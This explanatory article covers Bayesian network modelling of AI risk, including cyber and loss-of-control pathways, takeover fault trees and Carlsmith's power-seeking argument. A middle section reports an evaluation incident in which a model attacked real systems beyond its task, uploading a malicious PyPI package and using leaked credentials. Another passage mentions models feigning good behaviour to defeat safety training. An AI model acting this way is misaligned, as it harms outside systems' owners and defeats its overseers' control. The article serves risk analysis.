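# Bayesian networks for combining overlapping AI risk pathways

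## What a Bayesian network is, with a small AI example

A Bayesian network is a probability model in the form of a diagram. It consists of variables, arrows that join them without forming a loop, and a set of probabilities for each variable that depend only on the variables pointing to it. Someone who knows the values of some variables can use the network to compute the probabilities of the others, reasoning either from causes to outcomes (how likely is a disaster if a certain capability exists?) or from outcomes back to causes. Practitioners have used Bayesian networks in medical diagnosis, fault detection, actuarial work and intelligence analysis. More recently, several groups have proposed or built them for the risks of advanced AI.

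The standard source for the theory is *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988), by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl coined the name "Bayesian network", though Charniak (1991), in an introduction for readers without much probability, described the ideas as "a product of many hands". In *Bayesian Networks*, Pearl and Russell trace diagrams of this kind back to the geneticist Sewall Wright and date the modern version to the late 1970s, when researchers wanted to model how a reader combines expectations about meaning with what the eye sees. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Using the networks doesn't require a Bayesian view of statistics in general.

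### Why a list of risks is not enough

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of potential and observed AI risks, includes many overlapping entries. A pathway is a causal sequence from an AI capability or behaviour to a harm. Pathways overlap when they describe partly the same event, share a cause, or contribute to one another.

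Suppose one team puts the chance of an AI-assisted cyber disaster at 2.8%, and another puts the chance of a disaster from losing control of an AI system at 1.08%. A minister asks for the chance of at least one of them. To give a single figure, we also need to know how the two events depend on each other. If loss of control only ever happened when the cyber disaster also happened, the answer would be 2.8%. If the two disasters never occurred together, it would be 3.88%. Any figure in between is also consistent with the teams' estimates, and the chance of both disasters could be anything from zero to 1.08%.

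Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, reject adding up individual failure probabilities because AI risks mostly arise from interactions between components, users and surroundings. Multiplying separate probabilities as if they were independent is no safer. Jackson and colleagues found that most current AI risk models assume independence and rarely justify it, even though an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping that malware escape detection.

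### Nodes, tables and the product rule

Each variable in the network is a node. An arrow runs from a parent to a child, and the child's probabilities depend on the state of its parents. The modeller gives each node without parents a prior, which is its probability before the evidence is taken into account. Each node with parents gets a conditional probability table, which lists the node's probabilities for every combination of its parents' states. If the parents are yes/no variables, the table has two rows for one parent, four for two, and thirty-two for five. Evidence is the observed state of one or more nodes, and a node's posterior is its probability given that evidence.

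All the tables together fix the probability of every complete description of the world that the variables allow. If x1, …, xn stand for particular states of the n variables, then

P(x1, …, xn) = P(x1 | parents of x1) × P(x2 | parents of x2) × … × P(xn | parents of xn)

or, for short, the product over all i of P(xi | parents of xi). The bar means "given". A node without parents contributes its prior.

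This product rests on the assumption that once the states of a node's parents are fixed, the node is independent of everything that is not downstream of it. Pearl and Russell point out that the assumption and the product are equivalent. Most of the network's content is therefore in its missing arrows, because leaving out an arrow rules out a direct dependence, while drawing one only means that a direct dependence may exist.

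In return, the modeller needs far fewer probabilities. If the number of parents per node is capped, the count grows in proportion to the number of nodes, while an unrestricted table doubles with every yes/no variable added. A network of twenty such variables with at most two parents each needs no more than 80 probabilities. Without independence assumptions, it would need 1,048,575, which is more than any panel of experts could provide.

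### The example network

The structure and numbers of the small network below are invented, not taken from data or an expert, so the 20% for C is not an estimate of the current state of AI. Each variable is either true or false over the same fixed period.

| Node | Meaning | Parents | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A widely available AI can do long technical tasks unaided | none | 0.2 |
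| A | A cyber disaster | C | 0.10 if C, 0.01 if not |
| B | A loss-of-control disaster, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system | C | 0.05 if C, 0.001 if not |
| H | A or B, that is, at least one of the disasters | A and B | 1 if A or B is true, otherwise 0 |
| E | A high result on a benchmark (a standard test of AI ability) | C | 0.9 if C, 0.3 if not |

The arrows are C → A, C → B, C → E, A → H and B → H, and the product becomes

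P(C, A, B, H, E) = P(C) × P(A | C) × P(B | C) × P(H | A, B) × P(E | C).

In one complete description, the capability exists, a cyber disaster happens, no loss-of-control disaster happens, and the benchmark result is high. H must then be true. The probability of this combination is 0.2 × 0.10 × 0.95 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.0171, or about 1.7%.

The network needs seven free numbers: one for C and two each for A, B and E. H needs none, because it is true by definition whenever A or B is. An unrestricted table would need 31, because five yes/no variables have 32 combinations of states and their probabilities must sum to one. If H were a separate uncertain outcome, such as a death toll above some limit, its table would have four rows and the network would need eleven numbers.

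The network saves numbers by leaving out an arrow between A and B, so once the state of C is fixed, a cyber disaster does not make a loss-of-control disaster any more likely. A critic who expects an escaping AI system to break into other computers on its way out could fairly object to this and want the arrow included. That would take two extra numbers, because the table of the node the arrow points to would grow from two rows to four.

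### Reasoning forwards

To get the overall probability of A, weigh its two rows by how likely each row is to apply:

P(A) = 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.028, or 2.8%.

P(B) = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0108, or 1.08%.

These are the figures of the two teams above. For H it is easiest to start from the chance that neither disaster happens. If C is true, that chance is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, which leaves 14.5% for H. If C is false, it is 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.98901, which leaves about 1.1%. So

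P(H) = 0.2 × 0.145 + 0.8 × 0.01099 = 0.0378, or 3.8%.

The minister's question now has one answer instead of a range, because the network specifies that A and B depend on each other only through C. We did not need E, the benchmark result, in these calculations, because a node with no children doesn't affect the probabilities of the other nodes until someone observes it.

### Reasoning backwards

Now suppose that someone learns that H is true, and nothing more. A disaster has occurred, of unknown kind. How likely is it that the capability exists? Bayes' rule gives

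P(C | H) = P(H | C) × P(C) / P(H) = 0.145 × 0.2 / 0.0378 = 0.77.

We can get the same result by counting cases in 100,000 imagined worlds. The capability exists in 20,000 of them, and 2,900 of those have a disaster. Of the 80,000 worlds without it, about 879 have a disaster. The capability therefore exists in 2,900 of the 3,779 worlds with a disaster, so the prior of 20% rises to a posterior of 77%. This is the probability that the capability exists, which is not quite the same as the probability that it caused the disaster, since disasters also happen in worlds without it.

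With five nodes, all of this can be calculated by hand. Exact calculation is NP-hard, so the work can grow very rapidly as a network gains nodes and connections. When it becomes impractical, analysts use random sampling, which gives better approximations the longer it runs.

### Chain, common cause, common effect

Three small arrangements of arrows determine how information travels through any network, however large.

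The simplest structure is a chain. In Pearl and Russell's example, rain makes a pavement wet and wetness makes it slippery. Rain affects slipperiness only through wetness, so someone who already knows the pavement is wet learns nothing more about slipperiness from hearing that it rained. In the example network, C → A → H is a chain, and so is C → B → H. The capability C raises the probability of H from 1.1% to 14.5%, but it adds no information about H for an observer who already knows whether A and B have happened.

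In a common-cause structure, two arrows leave the same node, as in A ← C → B. A and B are each evidence about the other even though no arrow joins them. Learning that a loss-of-control disaster (B) has happened raises the probability that the capability (C) exists from 20% to 93%, which raises the probability of a cyber disaster (A) from 2.8% to 9.3%. Once we know whether C exists, learning about B no longer changes the probability of A. If the capability is certain to exist, that probability is 10% whether or not B has happened.

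A common effect, A → H ← B, behaves in the opposite way, and people find it the least intuitive. The causes can be independent until someone observes the effect. With C fixed as true, the common cause no longer links A and B, so A has a probability of 10% and learning about B doesn't change it. Learning that some disaster has occurred raises the probability of A to 69% (0.10 / 0.145) and makes A and B competing explanations. If we then learn that B happened, B accounts for the disaster and the probability of A falls back to 10%. Pearl calls this explaining away.

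When C is uncertain, both effects operate together. Given H alone, the probability of A is 0.028 / 0.0378, or 74%. Learning that B happened lowers it to 9%. It stays above the original 2.8% because, although B explains H without A, B is also strong evidence that the capability exists, and the capability makes cyber disasters more likely. A system of fixed rules such as "if there has been a disaster, suspect a cyberattack" has trouble with this, because the rule would apply just as strongly after another explanation was found.

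### Fault trees and event trees

Safety engineers used fault trees and event trees to combine failures long before Bayesian networks existed, and many AI risk analysts still use them. A fault tree starts from one unwanted event and works backwards, through AND and OR gates, to the basic failures that could produce it. H with its two parents is a fault tree with a single OR gate. An event tree starts from one initiating event and works forwards, splitting into success and failure at each safeguard until it reaches the possible outcomes. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. Touzet and colleagues sketch AI versions, including an event tree that begins with the release of a model able to design convincing phishing schemes and branches on whether criminals adapt it and whether existing defences detect this.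 The standard fault tree treats its basic failures as independent. This assumption makes the arithmetic very fast, but Shachter and Bertrand, in *Efficient Inference on Generalized Fault Diagrams*, judged it too restrictive for most problems, and in the example it would mean leaving out C. An event tree can let a later branch depend on an earlier one, but two separate trees cannot represent a cause they share. A Bayesian network can represent a gate as a table of zeros and ones, as it does for H, or use intermediate probabilities where the logic is uncertain. Bobbio and Portinale (2001), in *Improving the analysis of dependable systems*, translated fault trees into Bayesian networks, which allowed them to model dependence between components and to reason from an observed failure back to its likely causes.

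### When an arrow means a cause

The product rule does not require arrows to point from cause to effect. Pearl and Russell observe that Fire → Smoke and Smoke → Fire can represent exactly the same probabilities, but only the first is a causal network, and only a causal network gives the right answer about what happens when someone intervenes to change a variable. In our example, reversing the arrow from the capability C to the benchmark score E, and recalculating the tables, would leave every answer about observed evidence unchanged. But if a developer raised the score by training a model on the test questions, the reversed network would wrongly make the capability seem more likely. The original network handles this correctly by cutting the link into E, which leaves C at 20%. For the same reason, any claim that blocking C would prevent disasters requires C to be a cause of A and B, not just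 something that tends to accompany them.

### Two meanings of "marginal"

The 2.8% for A is a marginal probability, which is the overall probability of a node, summed over the states of all the other nodes. Marginal risk is the risk that a system or decision adds to the baseline risk, which is the risk in a stated comparison world, such as one without AI or without a particular model. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) use "marginal" in both senses in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They use "baseline marginal probability distribution" for a network's state before any new evidence, and elsewhere they criticise AI companies for a framing of "marginal risk" that compares each new model only with the AI already available. In the example network, P(H) = 3.8% is a marginal probability and also an absolute risk, meaning the total risk from all sources. It is not a marginal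 risk, because finding that requires a second calculation for a world without the AI system in question.

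## How shared causes change the combined risk

Different kinds of overlap between pathways require different fixes. If an analyst has counted one event under two headings, the headings need clearer definitions so that the event is counted only once. If two disasters have a common cause, the network needs a shared parent node for that cause, as C is for A and B in the example network. If one disaster can trigger another, the network needs an arrow from the first to the second.

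Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Global polycrisis*, similarly sorted the links between worldwide crises into common stresses (common causes), domino effects (triggers) and feedbacks between systems (triggers that run in a circle). Double counting is not on their list because it is an error in the description, not a link between events.

### One event under two headings

In 2026 several AI models broke into real computer systems while their developers were testing their hacking ability. The AI company Anthropic examined four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must retrieve hidden information from a target machine. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the case that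 worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security vendor's database.

This incident clearly belongs in a register of cyber incidents. It arguably also belongs in a register of control failures, since the model kept attacking outside systems despite considerable evidence that they were real. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the three incidents then known as closer to operational failures. By September, the company had found a fourth and judged the models' behaviour misaligned, citing biased reasoning and recklessness. An analyst who entered the three July incidents under cyberattacks and the four September ones under loss of control,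 then added the two totals, would count seven incidents instead of four.

None of these incidents was a disaster, and whether a larger version would make B true depends on how B is defined. In the example network, B is true only if people can no longer correct or stop the system. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight, and one of the models stopped its attack once it identified its surroundings as real. Under a looser definition, such as an AI system acting outside the limits of its task, all four incidents would count.

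The usual lists of AI risks make this kind of double counting easy. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats cyber offence and sudden loss of control as separate catastrophic risks, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also lists cyber offence and loss of control separately. Separate headings help with choosing safeguards, but one event can still fall under both.

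The example network has the same weakness. "A and B" is true if two separate disasters happen in the period or if a single disaster meets both definitions. The difference doesn't matter for H, at least one disaster, but it does matter if someone assigns a damage figure to each node and adds them up, because the single disaster's damage is then counted twice. An arrow from A to B would not fix this, since an event doesn't cause itself. The modeller could instead use one node whose states distinguish a single event of both kinds from two separate events.

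### Common cause or trigger?

Two disasters will coincide more often than by chance if they share a cause or if one triggers the other, so a record of past incidents may not be enough to tell which is happening. In the example network, learning of a cyber disaster (A) raises the probability of B from 1.08% to 3.6%, only because A is evidence of the common cause, C. Preventing every cyber disaster would leave the probability of B at 1.08%.

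Now suppose that a cyber disaster can also lead to a loss of control, for instance because attackers disable the systems used to monitor and shut down AI. We add an arrow from A to B and set P(B | C, A) = 0.3 and P(B | C, not A) = 0.05, leaving the probability of B at 0.001 whenever C is false. The overall probability of B rises to 1.58%. Learning that A has happened now raises it to 21%, and preventing every cyber disaster would bring it back down from 1.58% to 1.08%. Spending on cyber defence can therefore also reduce the risk of loss of control in this network, which it could not do without the arrow from A to B.

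Khakzad and colleagues (2013) used Bayesian networks to model domino effects in industrial plants, where a fire in one tank may set off the next and a small failure can grow into a major accident. Jackson and colleagues cite this work in their paper on cyber thresholds. They consider it relevant to autonomous AI agents because major accidents are rare in both settings and the potential for cascades is high.

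### At least one disaster, or both

The probability of at least one of two events (their union) and the probability of both (their intersection) are tied together:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The subtraction removes the worlds that the sum has counted twice. The table compares what different assumptions about dependence do to the example.

| Assumption | P(A) | P(B) | Both | At least one |
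|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B independent | 2.8% | 1.08% | 0.03% | 3.85% |
| Common cause C (the example network) | 2.8% | 1.08% | 0.10% | 3.78% |
| Common cause C and an arrow from A to B | 2.8% | 1.58% | 0.60% | 3.78% |
| Dependence unknown | 2.8% | 1.08% | 0 to 1.08% | 2.8% to 3.88% |

The ranges in the last row are Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who derived them in 1935. For any two events, whatever the dependence between them,

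max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B))

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

Treating A and B as independent overstates the chance of at least one disaster by about 2%, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs, but it understates the chance of both by a factor of more than three. When events are rare, the chance of both is such a small part of the sum of their individual chances that even a large error in it barely changes the chance of at least one. An analyst can therefore nearly ignore dependence here when reporting only the chance of at least one disaster, but not when assessing compound disasters. The two disasters together could do far more harm than the sum of each alone if people needed AI systems they could still control to repair the damage from a cyber disaster.

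The trigger has an even more lopsided effect. Adding an arrow from C to B leaves the chance of at least one disaster at 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%, but raises the chance of both from 0.5% to 3%. The arrow changes the probability of B only when a cyber disaster has happened, and H is already true in those cases.

That result assumes the 5% is the chance of losing control when no cyber disaster has happened. Experts asked for "the probability of a loss-of-control disaster if the capability exists" might well include cyber-triggered cases in their 5%. Three of the five percentage points would then come from cases with a cyber disaster, and P(B | C, not A) would be only 2.2%. The chance of at least one disaster under C would fall to 12%, so the wording of the question affects the total here more than whether the arrow is included.

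The error grows slowly as pathways are added. With ten pathways, each a child of C with the same table as A, adding the probabilities gives 28%, the independence formula gives 24.7%, and the correct answer is 20.7%. The independence formula, one minus the product of each route's chance of failing, is the standard one for alternative routes to the same outcome. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use it in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, but where two routes pass through the same node, they compute that node once instead of combining the routes' totals. They also allow for routes that exclude each other, as when an attacker must choose between smuggling data out through disguised network traffic and having an insider carry it out on a USB stick. The probability of both is then zero, so adding the routes' probabilities gives the exact answer.

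### Steps that must all succeed

Independence is a far more dangerous assumption when a disaster requires several things to go right for the attacker. Suppose that an attack has three necessary steps and that C is a parent of each. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 if C is true and 0.1 if it is not, independently of the other steps once C is fixed. The marginal probability of each step is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24%. Multiplying the marginal probabilities gives

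0.24 × 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.014, or 1.4%.

The correct calculation handles the two kinds of world separately:

0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.1³ = 0.103, or 10.3%.

The first answer is too low by a factor of more than seven. Nearly all successful attacks happen when the capability exists, because all three steps are then easy. The error grows quickly as steps are added. With five such steps, multiplication gives 0.08%, while the correct answer is 6.6%, about eighty times as much. A more detailed breakdown of an attack can therefore make the estimate worse if the analyst keeps multiplying marginal probabilities. The error in the previous table was in the opposite direction. When a common cause helps every pathway, assuming independence overstates the chance that at least one succeeds and understates the chance that all do.

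Analysts can avoid the error without including C in the network if they ask for each step's probability given that the earlier steps succeeded, as Murray and colleagues do. In the example, the three answers would be 24%, 57% and 76%, and their product is 10.3%. But these probabilities are hard to estimate well. An expert who considers the third step in isolation will say 24%. To reach 76%, the expert has to notice that two successes make it 94% likely that the attacker has a highly capable AI.

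With layers of protection, a disaster happens only if every layer fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is one in ten, and nine of the techniques add no protection. The true correlation is presumably somewhere in between, but even a small amount can make the joint risk far higher than one in ten billion. If a condition that defeats all ten layers has a 1% chance of arising, the chance of joint failure is at least 1%, however good the layers are otherwise.

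Dung and Mai checked seven AI safety techniques against seven ways they could fail, which helps show what conditions might defeat several techniques at once. Three of the techniques train a model on feedback from people, from another AI, or from a supervisor weaker than the model. These three share almost all their failure modes. For example, all three could fail if models learned early in training to feign good behaviour, or if judging an answer were about as hard as producing it. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which reads and alters a model's internal states, have largely complementary weaknesses. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. A shared failure mode shows that two techniques could fail together, but not how likely this is. It is still a candidate for a common parent node in the network, which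 separate estimates of each technique's reliability would miss.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers a software development process in which AI models write the code, defend it and test it. If all three models come from the same source, they share blind spots, so the builder can introduce a flaw that the defender overlooks and the tester never looks for. The paper also cites evidence from many pairs of models that their errors become more correlated as capability rises. If that holds generally, a correlation measured on older models will be too low for newer ones.

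### Copulas and the price of correlation

A common parent is the natural choice when the modeller can name the shared cause. If two quantities obviously move together but nobody can say why, statisticians often use a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one while leaving each unchanged.

In a copula model, A and B each have a hidden score between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A happens if its score is below 0.028 and B happens if its score is below 0.0108, so each event keeps its own probability however the scores are related. The copula is the rule that relates the scores. The chance of both disasters is 0.03% if the scores are independent and 1.08%, the upper Fréchet bound, if they are identical. A copula that makes the scores identical in 6.7% of cases and independent in the rest gives 0.10%, the same as the example network.

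The match is only numerical because the copula contains no node for C. An analyst therefore can't enter a benchmark result that should raise the probabilities of both A and B, or calculate what would happen if someone blocked C. The choice of copula also matters a great deal for rare events, since two copulas with the same overall correlation can give very different probabilities that two extreme outcomes coincide. Murray and colleagues mention copulas as an option for cases without an identifiable cause, but for simplicity they left them out of their cyber models and represented shared causes with common parent nodes.

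A further objection is that modelling dependencies requires many more estimates. A model with n uncertain parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with a possible correlation. As Jackson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, five parameters have ten pairs and ten parameters have forty-five. Experts who struggle to give ten probabilities will not give forty-five correlations with any confidence. Jackson and colleagues add that modelling the dependencies explicitly can introduce new parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose, which they see as a practical argument for small models.

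Leaving out a dependence amounts to estimating it as zero. In the three-step attack, a modeller who badly underrates the influence of C and uses 0.6 and 0.15 instead of 0.8 and 0.1 still gets 24% for each step, but gets 4.6% for the whole attack instead of 10.3%. One who overrates it and uses 1 and 0.05 gets 20%. Both are wrong by a factor of about two, while assuming independence gives 1.4%, which is wrong by a factor of seven. But if the steps really were independent, 1.4% would be correct and the modeller who included C would report 10.3%. The case for including a rough dependence therefore depends on how sure the modeller is that it exists. That seems fairly safe to assume for AI capabilities, which tend to improve together. For alternative pathways, the choice matters little because a bad estimate of the dependence gives nearly the same total as no estimate.

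A common parent also requires far fewer numbers than a full set of correlations. Ten yes/no steps with one shared parent need 21 numbers: a prior for the parent and two probabilities for each step. Ten separate probabilities and forty-five correlations make 55 numbers, and even those don't fully determine the steps' joint behavior. But C is either true or false, while real capability comes in degrees. Even when C is true, a more capable system may still make several steps easier at once. Jackson and colleagues, in the cyber paper, warn that nodes whose only states are success and failure can leave out such interaction effects.

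When no estimate of the dependence is defensible, the analyst can report bounds. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, review methods for calculating with incomplete information, including about dependence. For the three-step attack, the Fréchet bounds are 0 and 24%, a range of little use for setting policy. Under the modest assumption that whatever helps one step also helps the others, or at least doesn't hinder them, the lower bound rises to 1.4%, the probability if the steps are independent, and the upper bound stays at 24%. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, also give up precision by asking assessors for coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities.

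### Feedback loops

So far every influence has run in one direction. But an AI system that has escaped control might break into other computers, and the computers it captures might make it harder to stop. Representing both effects requires an arrow from A to B and another from B to A, and a Bayesian network cannot contain both.

Bayesian networks ban loops because, when two events each depend on the other, the product rule can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. For example, with C fixed as true, suppose a cyber disaster (A) has probability 0.3 if control has been lost (B) and 0.10 if not, while B keeps its earlier probabilities of 0.3 if A occurs and 0.05 if not. The product rule then assigns 9% to both disasters, 7% to A alone, 3.5% to B alone and 85.5% to neither. These add up to 105%, so they are not a valid probability distribution. Each table looks reasonable, but multiplying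 them treats each event as settled before the other.

The usual fix is a dynamic Bayesian network, which copies the network over successive time steps and has arrows only from earlier copies to later ones. Either disaster in the first half of the period can then influence the other in the second half without creating a loop. Suppose that C is true, that A has a 5% chance and B a 2.5% chance in each half, and that either disaster in the first half raises the chance of the other in the second half to 30%. The chance that both have happened by the end is 2.4%, compared with 0.5% without the feedback. The chance of at least one is 14.2% either way, because the feedback begins only after a disaster has occurred.

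With two time steps, the influence can pass across only once. To follow a loop around several times, the modeller needs steps shorter than the loop, and loops in AI risk run at very different speeds. Jackson and colleagues describe attackers and defenders reacting to each other within a single attack, over hours, days or weeks, while both sides' methods change from month to month. Modelling a year takes 12 copies of the network in monthly steps and 8,760 in hourly steps. The copies can share their tables if the probabilities stay the same from one step to the next, but adaptation changes the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues consider time-indexed nodes feasible but expect them to substantially increase the number of parameters and the uncertainty.

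Murray and colleagues chose a static network because they had a one-year horizon and scarce data. They judged that Markov models, which track a system as it moves between states, would need many states and parameters that are rarely observed. Jackson and colleagues discuss two other options: revising a static network often, or simulating attackers and defenders as interacting agents. Participants in their workshop doubted that the field had the resources to keep models up to date.

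A static network leaves out feedback loops, so it may underestimate or overestimate the risk. In the example, the captured computers increase the risk with each round, but defenders who tighten security after a first attack make the next one less likely. Revising the network often can account for slow changes, such as new defences or more capable models, but not for a cascade that begins and ends between two revisions.

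## Choosing the variables and arrows

The calculations so far took the example network's nodes and arrows as given. For a real risk, the modeller has to choose them, usually starting from a statement such as "AI could make cyberattacks much worse". Research teams have turned similar worries about AI into very different diagrams, and the choice of diagram can affect the answer as much as the probabilities do.

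### Exact states

Each node should be defined so that nobody could dispute its state once the period is over. Decision analysts call this the clarity test: someone who knew every fact about the future should be able to tell which state the node is in without having to interpret the definition. Node C in the example network, "a widely available AI can do long technical tasks unaided", fails this test because two experts who gave it 20% and 60% might expect exactly the same future and disagree only about the word "long". A better version would be: "By the end of 2027, an AI system that any member of the public can buy or download completes, without help, at least half of a named set of programming tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours or more."

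An exact definition can exclude dangerous cases. If a developer sold such a system only to approved customers, the new C would be false, yet a leak or a careless customer could still lead to a cyber disaster. The modeller then has to loosen the definition, add a node for restricted access, or accept that the row of A's table where C is false must cover some of the danger.

To decide on arrows, the modeller can ask, for each pair of nodes, whether learning the state of one would still change the probability of the other once the states of their parents are known. If it would, the diagram is missing an arrow or a common cause. There is little data to answer this question when no disaster of the relevant kind has happened, so modellers of AI risk have relied mostly on published arguments.

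### Networks and trees for an AI takeover

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one scenario. People build an AI that can improve itself, its successors become far more intelligent than humans, and one or more of them gain enough power to dominate the world and use it to cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

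- It is possible to reach superintelligence by self-improvement.
- Someone builds the first self-improving system.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Lower layers of the tree show how each condition could come about. For example, the self-improving system might be a new design or an emulation of a human brain. Most lists of possibilities end with a catch-all "other" node.

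Barrett and Baum drew a gate labelled "AND/OR?" where they were unsure of the logic. For instance, they could not tell whether safety fails only when every safety measure in a group fails, or as soon as one does. In the example network, reading H as "A and B" instead of "A or B" would lower its probability from 3.8% to 0.10%. A modeller who found both readings equally plausible could give each half the weight and report 1.9%.

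The tree also includes decision nodes, whose states someone chooses, for five interventions such as review boards for risky research. A Bayesian network with decision nodes is called an influence diagram. The model uses only true and false values, not probabilities, so its output is a set of combinations of these values that lead to catastrophe. It leaves out misuse by people and any loss of control that does not begin with self-improvement.

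The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability of a related scenario in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). His argument concerns AI systems with advanced capabilities that make plans and understand their strategic position. It has six premises, all about the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability if all earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
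| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

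The MTAIR project (Modelling Transformative AI Risks) began with a hand-drawn map of arguments about advanced AI. In 2023 its members turned the six steps of Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model with a slider for each probability, and entered estimates from experts who had reviewed his report. The median reviewer's answers implied a 9% chance of catastrophe, but individual results varied widely, and a few reviewers gave no usable figures because they did not accept the six steps. Users could also give weight to more general considerations, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe have failed. The model included only one detailed route to catastrophe and treated errors in the six estimates as unrelated.

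Participants in a workshop on the model had trouble with its definitions. A takeover through manipulation and economic pressure might never involve $1 trillion of damage, and they were unsure whether money spent on defence should count towards that figure. They also wanted to split the third premise, because "alignment is hard" could mean that aligned systems are difficult to build or that someone will build a misaligned one. If aligned systems exist alongside misaligned ones, they might help with defence, which would change the estimates for the later premises.

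An entry for a forecasting prize from the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation, turned the takeover argument into a Bayesian network with eleven yes/no nodes. Five have no parents and cover whether an AI of human-level generality is affordable, whether a workable design exists, whether its dangerous features are hidden from its users, whether those users misunderstand the system they put it into, and whether that system gives an AI the means to cause a catastrophe. The next three nodes are modeled on criminal trials, where the AI needs a motive (misaligned goals), an opportunity (escape from human control) and the means (enough power). Two more cover the incentive to build the AI and whether anyone succeeds, and the last node is the catastrophe.

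This network gives a 1.7% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and 6.5% by 2100. If such an AI has been built, these probabilities rise to 5.3% and 11%. The design node is a common parent of motive, opportunity and means. With the central inputs for 2070, all three are present in 6.1% of cases, whereas multiplying their marginal probabilities would give 2.5%.

Single guesses also have a large effect on the result. The network gives the surrounding system a 20% chance of being vulnerable in 2070 and treats that vulnerability as necessary for catastrophe, so the chance of catastrophe cannot exceed 20%. The central inputs give a 2.9% chance of catastrophe if users cannot see the AI's dangerous features but only 0.2% if they can, because the network assumes that hardly anyone wants an AI known to be misaligned and uncontrollable. Several of these numbers were labelled as placeholders. The network has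 no nodes for rival AI systems or for defences after deployment, and success or failure in one year does not affect the next.

*Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) uses a language model to extract networks from written arguments. The software first rewrites a text as a hierarchy of claims and their causes. It then generates questions about the probability of each claim under each combination of causes, and searches the text for answers. The nodes are therefore the claims made in the text. Meyer applied the method to Carlsmith's report and says it takes minutes of computation instead of weeks of manual work. For comparison, two people extracted networks by hand, and they agreed more closely on structure than on probabilities.

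The resulting network formalizes an author's argument, which helps find where two authors disagree, but it isn't an independent estimate of the risk. Anything missing from the text will also be missing from the network. Written arguments rarely supply a whole conditional probability table. An author who writes that misalignment would "probably" lead to disaster has given a rough probability of disaster with misalignment, but none without it. If the language model supplies the missing probability, that number isn't the author's. Meyer calls the validation preliminary and proposes tests with contradictory, circular and deliberately misleading texts.

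### From a company threshold to a network

These takeover models start from a story about the future, but Jackson and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on cyber thresholds from the University of California, Berkeley, start from the limits that AI companies set for themselves. One of Microsoft's thresholds, for example, is "meaningful uplift" to the ability of a low- to medium-skilled actor to carry out highly disruptive attacks. They find six recurring elements in these limits: the attacker's skill, new attack strategies, the discovery of unknown software flaws, attacks on infrastructure, operations with several stages, and full automation. Most of the thresholds include no probabilities and no definitions of words like "meaningful". Exceptions include that of the coding company Magic, which referred to a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks.

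The proposal is to break each element down into variables until they describe it fully, then make each variable a node with a few precisely defined states. For example, "payload quality" could have a state called "expert-level". Defences become nodes too, because the same AI capability is more dangerous against a victim who is slow to detect and contain an attack. An analyst can then ask which capability would push the risk over the threshold if it improved unexpectedly, or which defence would reduce the risk most.

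Jackson and colleagues apply this to a sample threshold of their own. The threshold is crossed if AI changes attackers' methods so much that they outpace defence, or if it causes "a rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape". They concede that this wording still has some of the faults they criticise. They then narrow the question, first to deception of people and then to phishing, in which attackers send messages that appear to come from a trusted source.

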